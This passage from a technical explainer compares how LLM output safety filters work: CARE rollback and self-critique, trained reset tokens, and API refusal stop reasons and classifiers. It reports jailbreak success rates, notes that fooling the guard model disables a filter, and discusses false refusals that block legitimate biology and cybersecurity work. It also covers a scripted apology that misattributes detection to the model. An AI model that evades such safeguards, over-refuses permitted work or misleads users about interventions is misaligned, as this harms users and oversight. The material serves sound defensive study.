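Hu and colleagues compared this with two methods that change logits: contrastive decoding and a reward-guided method that raises the logits of tokens the guard model considers safe. They applied each method to every token, and then only after a rollback. The table shows results at the highest strength tested. Quality is the percentage of replies that GPT-4o preferred to its own, and delay is the average number of tokens a reader has to wait for.

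| Method | Harmful replies (%) | Quality | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, every token | 6.55 | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Contrastive, after a rollback | 4.57 | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Reward-guided, every token | 11.59 | 53.12 | Not reported |
| Reward-guided, after a rollback | 6.59 | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Plain retry, after a rollback | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Self-critique, after a rollback | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.06 |

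Intervening selectively made the biggest difference to quality. Contrastive decoding ruined the text when applied to every token, but the text was usable when it was applied only after a rollback. Self-critique was about as safe as contrastive decoding after a rollback and produced better replies. Self-critique delayed replies by an average of 57 tokens. Every reader waits for 40 of those at the start, and the other 17 come from rollbacks, which works out to roughly 0.4 rollbacks per reply.

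The model didn't need to reflect much for this to work. When the software inserted only the opening apology and let the model continue, the harmful rate was 6.09%, compared with 10.06% for a plain retry. That drop is about 70% of the one the full self-critique achieved. Starting with "...wait" instead of the apology worked equally well.

### The trade-off in CARE

Hu and colleagues concede that their filter reduces the trade-off between safety, quality and speed but does not remove it. With longer buffers, the harmful rate fell to about 1%, but the average delay rose to about 120 tokens and quality gradually declined. Allowing more retries with a short buffer lowered the harmful rate less, and it levelled off near 4.5%. A longer buffer probably helps because the filter can roll back to before the harmful passage began.

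They also tested a less compute-intensive version that stops checking after the first rollback and applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the reply. At full strength, it lowered the rate of harmful replies from 4.57% to 3.54%, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41.

If every retry fails, the software lets the reply continue, so the reader may still receive harmful text. Hu and colleagues suggest, as future work, making the software refuse firmly at that point. They also acknowledge that an attacker who fools the guard model disables the whole filter.

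The evaluation has a related weakness, because the classifier that triggered the rollbacks also scored the final replies. If it misses some kind of harm, it will neither trigger a rollback nor count the reply as harmful. The true rate of harmful replies could therefore be higher than 4.53%. The delay figures also leave out the running time of the guard model, which has 13 billion parameters and is nearly twice the size of the model it was checking. All the main results come from testing one model on a single set of prompts.

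*SafeSpec* (2026), a newer rollback filter, intervened an average of 0.04 times per prompt when Qwen3-32B answered harmless mathematics and science questions, so it affected at most about four prompts in 100. Few of those questions are likely to resemble harmful requests, so the rate on sensitive but legitimate subjects could be much higher.

### A model trained to start again

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B to check their own replies. When a reply is becoming unsafe, the model writes a special reset token and begins a new reply. The API discards everything up to the reset token and returns the rest.

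The training examples contained the start of an unsafe reply, followed by a reset token and a safe reply. A second round of training rewarded resets after unsafe openings and penalised resets after safe ones. The abandoned text stays in the model's context while it writes the new reply, which may help it avoid repeating the mistake.

With resets, Llama gave unsafe replies to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma, the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%. (The abstract gives 6.1% as the starting figure for Llama, which does not match the paper's table.) Llama scored higher on MT-Bench with resets, at 7.12 against 6.68, while Gemma scored slightly lower. Four kinds of attack, including one designed to prevent resets, succeeded 62% to 85% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 3% to 37% of the time against the version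 with resets.

Llama reset on about half of the harmful prompts, although the ordinary model gave unsafe replies to only about one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets discarded safe text. On these prompts, readers waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced 12% less usable text in a given time. A small negative logit bias on the reset token removed most of the delay and lost output while keeping safety similar. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

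Unlike CARE, this method needs no guard model while it runs, and a reset removes the whole reply, not just the last 40 tokens. But a developer must retrain the model to change what counts as unsafe, whereas with CARE they only need to replace the guard model. The two papers' safety figures are not comparable because they used different models, prompts and classifiers.

### Refusals outside the schema

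A strict schema mask would block refusals written as prose, such as those Claude Haiku gave when it had to fill in required fields. OpenAI and Anthropic let refusals bypass the schema to avoid this.

OpenAI still returns safety refusals in a separate field called "refusal", according to a guide whose examples use GPT-5.6. A program that reads the data without first checking this field will probably find no data where it expected an object, and it may crash or save an empty record. OpenAI's content filter can also stop a reply in JSON mode, which may leave the JSON incomplete. The API then gives "content_filter" as the reason for finishing.

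Claude's API uses a stop reason, a short code for why generation ended. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, which covers models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema and has the stop reason "refusal". The response still has the success status code, 200, and the developer pays for the tokens. A program that checks only the status code will pass the refusal to its JSON parser, which will fail. The developer might then blame the model's formatting and send the request again, but the same model will usually refuse again.

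Anthropic's documentation is less clear about which refusals carry this stop reason. *Handle streaming refusals* attributes it to classifiers that monitor the output, and lists refusals written by the model itself as ordinary text. The guide to structured outputs doesn't make this distinction. A developer therefore can't assume that every refusal will have this stop reason.

With Claude, adding a reasoning field to the schema may lead to a refusal, because Anthropic restricts attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead and to let the model reason in its separate thinking section, where the grammar doesn't apply.

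### Classifiers that halt the output

Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply before it begins or partway through. The response then includes a category, such as "cyber" for possible help with hacking, and usually a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text. A program that ignores the stop reason could present the fragment as a complete answer. If the classifier stopped a list of ten instructions after the fourth, the user might take those four for the full procedure.

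Ordinary monitoring won't reveal the problem either. Anthropic warns that refusals don't count towards error rates, and that the results for a batch of requests list a refused one as "succeeded".

Anthropic's guides don't give false-refusal rates for these classifiers, but its billing rules show which ones it considers most accurate. If a classifier stops a request before any output, the developer pays only in the categories where Anthropic measured few false positives as of September 2026. These are biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The list excludes cybersecurity and general harms, so false refusals are probably more common there. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users should expect the filter to intervene often even in routine cybersecurity work.

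A filter with a low rate of false positives can still block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic says its biology filter is meant to catch a large share of questions with both beneficial and harmful uses, and the company does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. Blocking a vaccine researcher's question might therefore count as a correct decision, though the researcher would see it as a false refusal. The classifiers also read files, search results and other material, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

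Anthropic can pass a blocked request to a different Claude model to reduce this problem. The Claude apps do this by default, notify the user of the switch, and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. If the user turns off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

Developers using the API have to request the switch. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where one model took over from another. For about an hour, the API may send later turns in the conversation straight to the replacement model. Those turns have no marker because there was no refusal, but according to Anthropic, developers can still identify them from the model's name and the usage record.

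### Silent rewrites and visible stops

The table compares what each kind of filter gives the reader and what evidence of the intervention comes with it.

| Filter | What the reader gets | Evidence of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores (SafeDecoding) | A refusal or answer in the model's usual voice | None in the text |
| Rollback (CARE) | A continuous reply, perhaps with an apology | None, or an apology without the deleted text |
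| Trained reset | A new reply | None in the returned text |
| Stop | A fragment or nothing | A stop reason, usually with a category |
| Stop, then another model | A reply from the second model | Usually a marker or notice, and the model's name |

Hu and colleagues describe CARE's whole process as "invisible to the end-user" and treat this as an advantage. Hiding the process spares the reader an interruption, but someone with a legitimate question can't tell whether an answer is vague because the model knows little or because a filter removed the useful part. They therefore have no reason to rephrase the question or report a mistake. A researcher who tests only the final text would also overestimate the safety of the underlying model, because they would not see the harmful drafts.

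The self-critique is visible to the reader as an apology in the reply, and this apology can mislead. The words "I just realized" suggest that the model noticed the problem, but the guard model detected it, and the software instructed the model to begin that way. If the guard model was wrong, the reply may include an apology for a harmless sentence that the reader never saw.

A visible stop avoids this confusion but leaves the user with less help, especially where false refusals are common. An attacker can also learn from it that a filter acted, and sometimes which category was involved, which a silent filter would hide. This is a reasonable argument for showing the public less detail, but the developer still needs a record of the intervention to measure false refusals and judge the model.

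A filter can also retry an answer openly. Anthropic already does this by labelling the switch to another model. CARE could similarly log the guard model's decisions and add a short notice to the reply, which would not need to repeat the deleted text.
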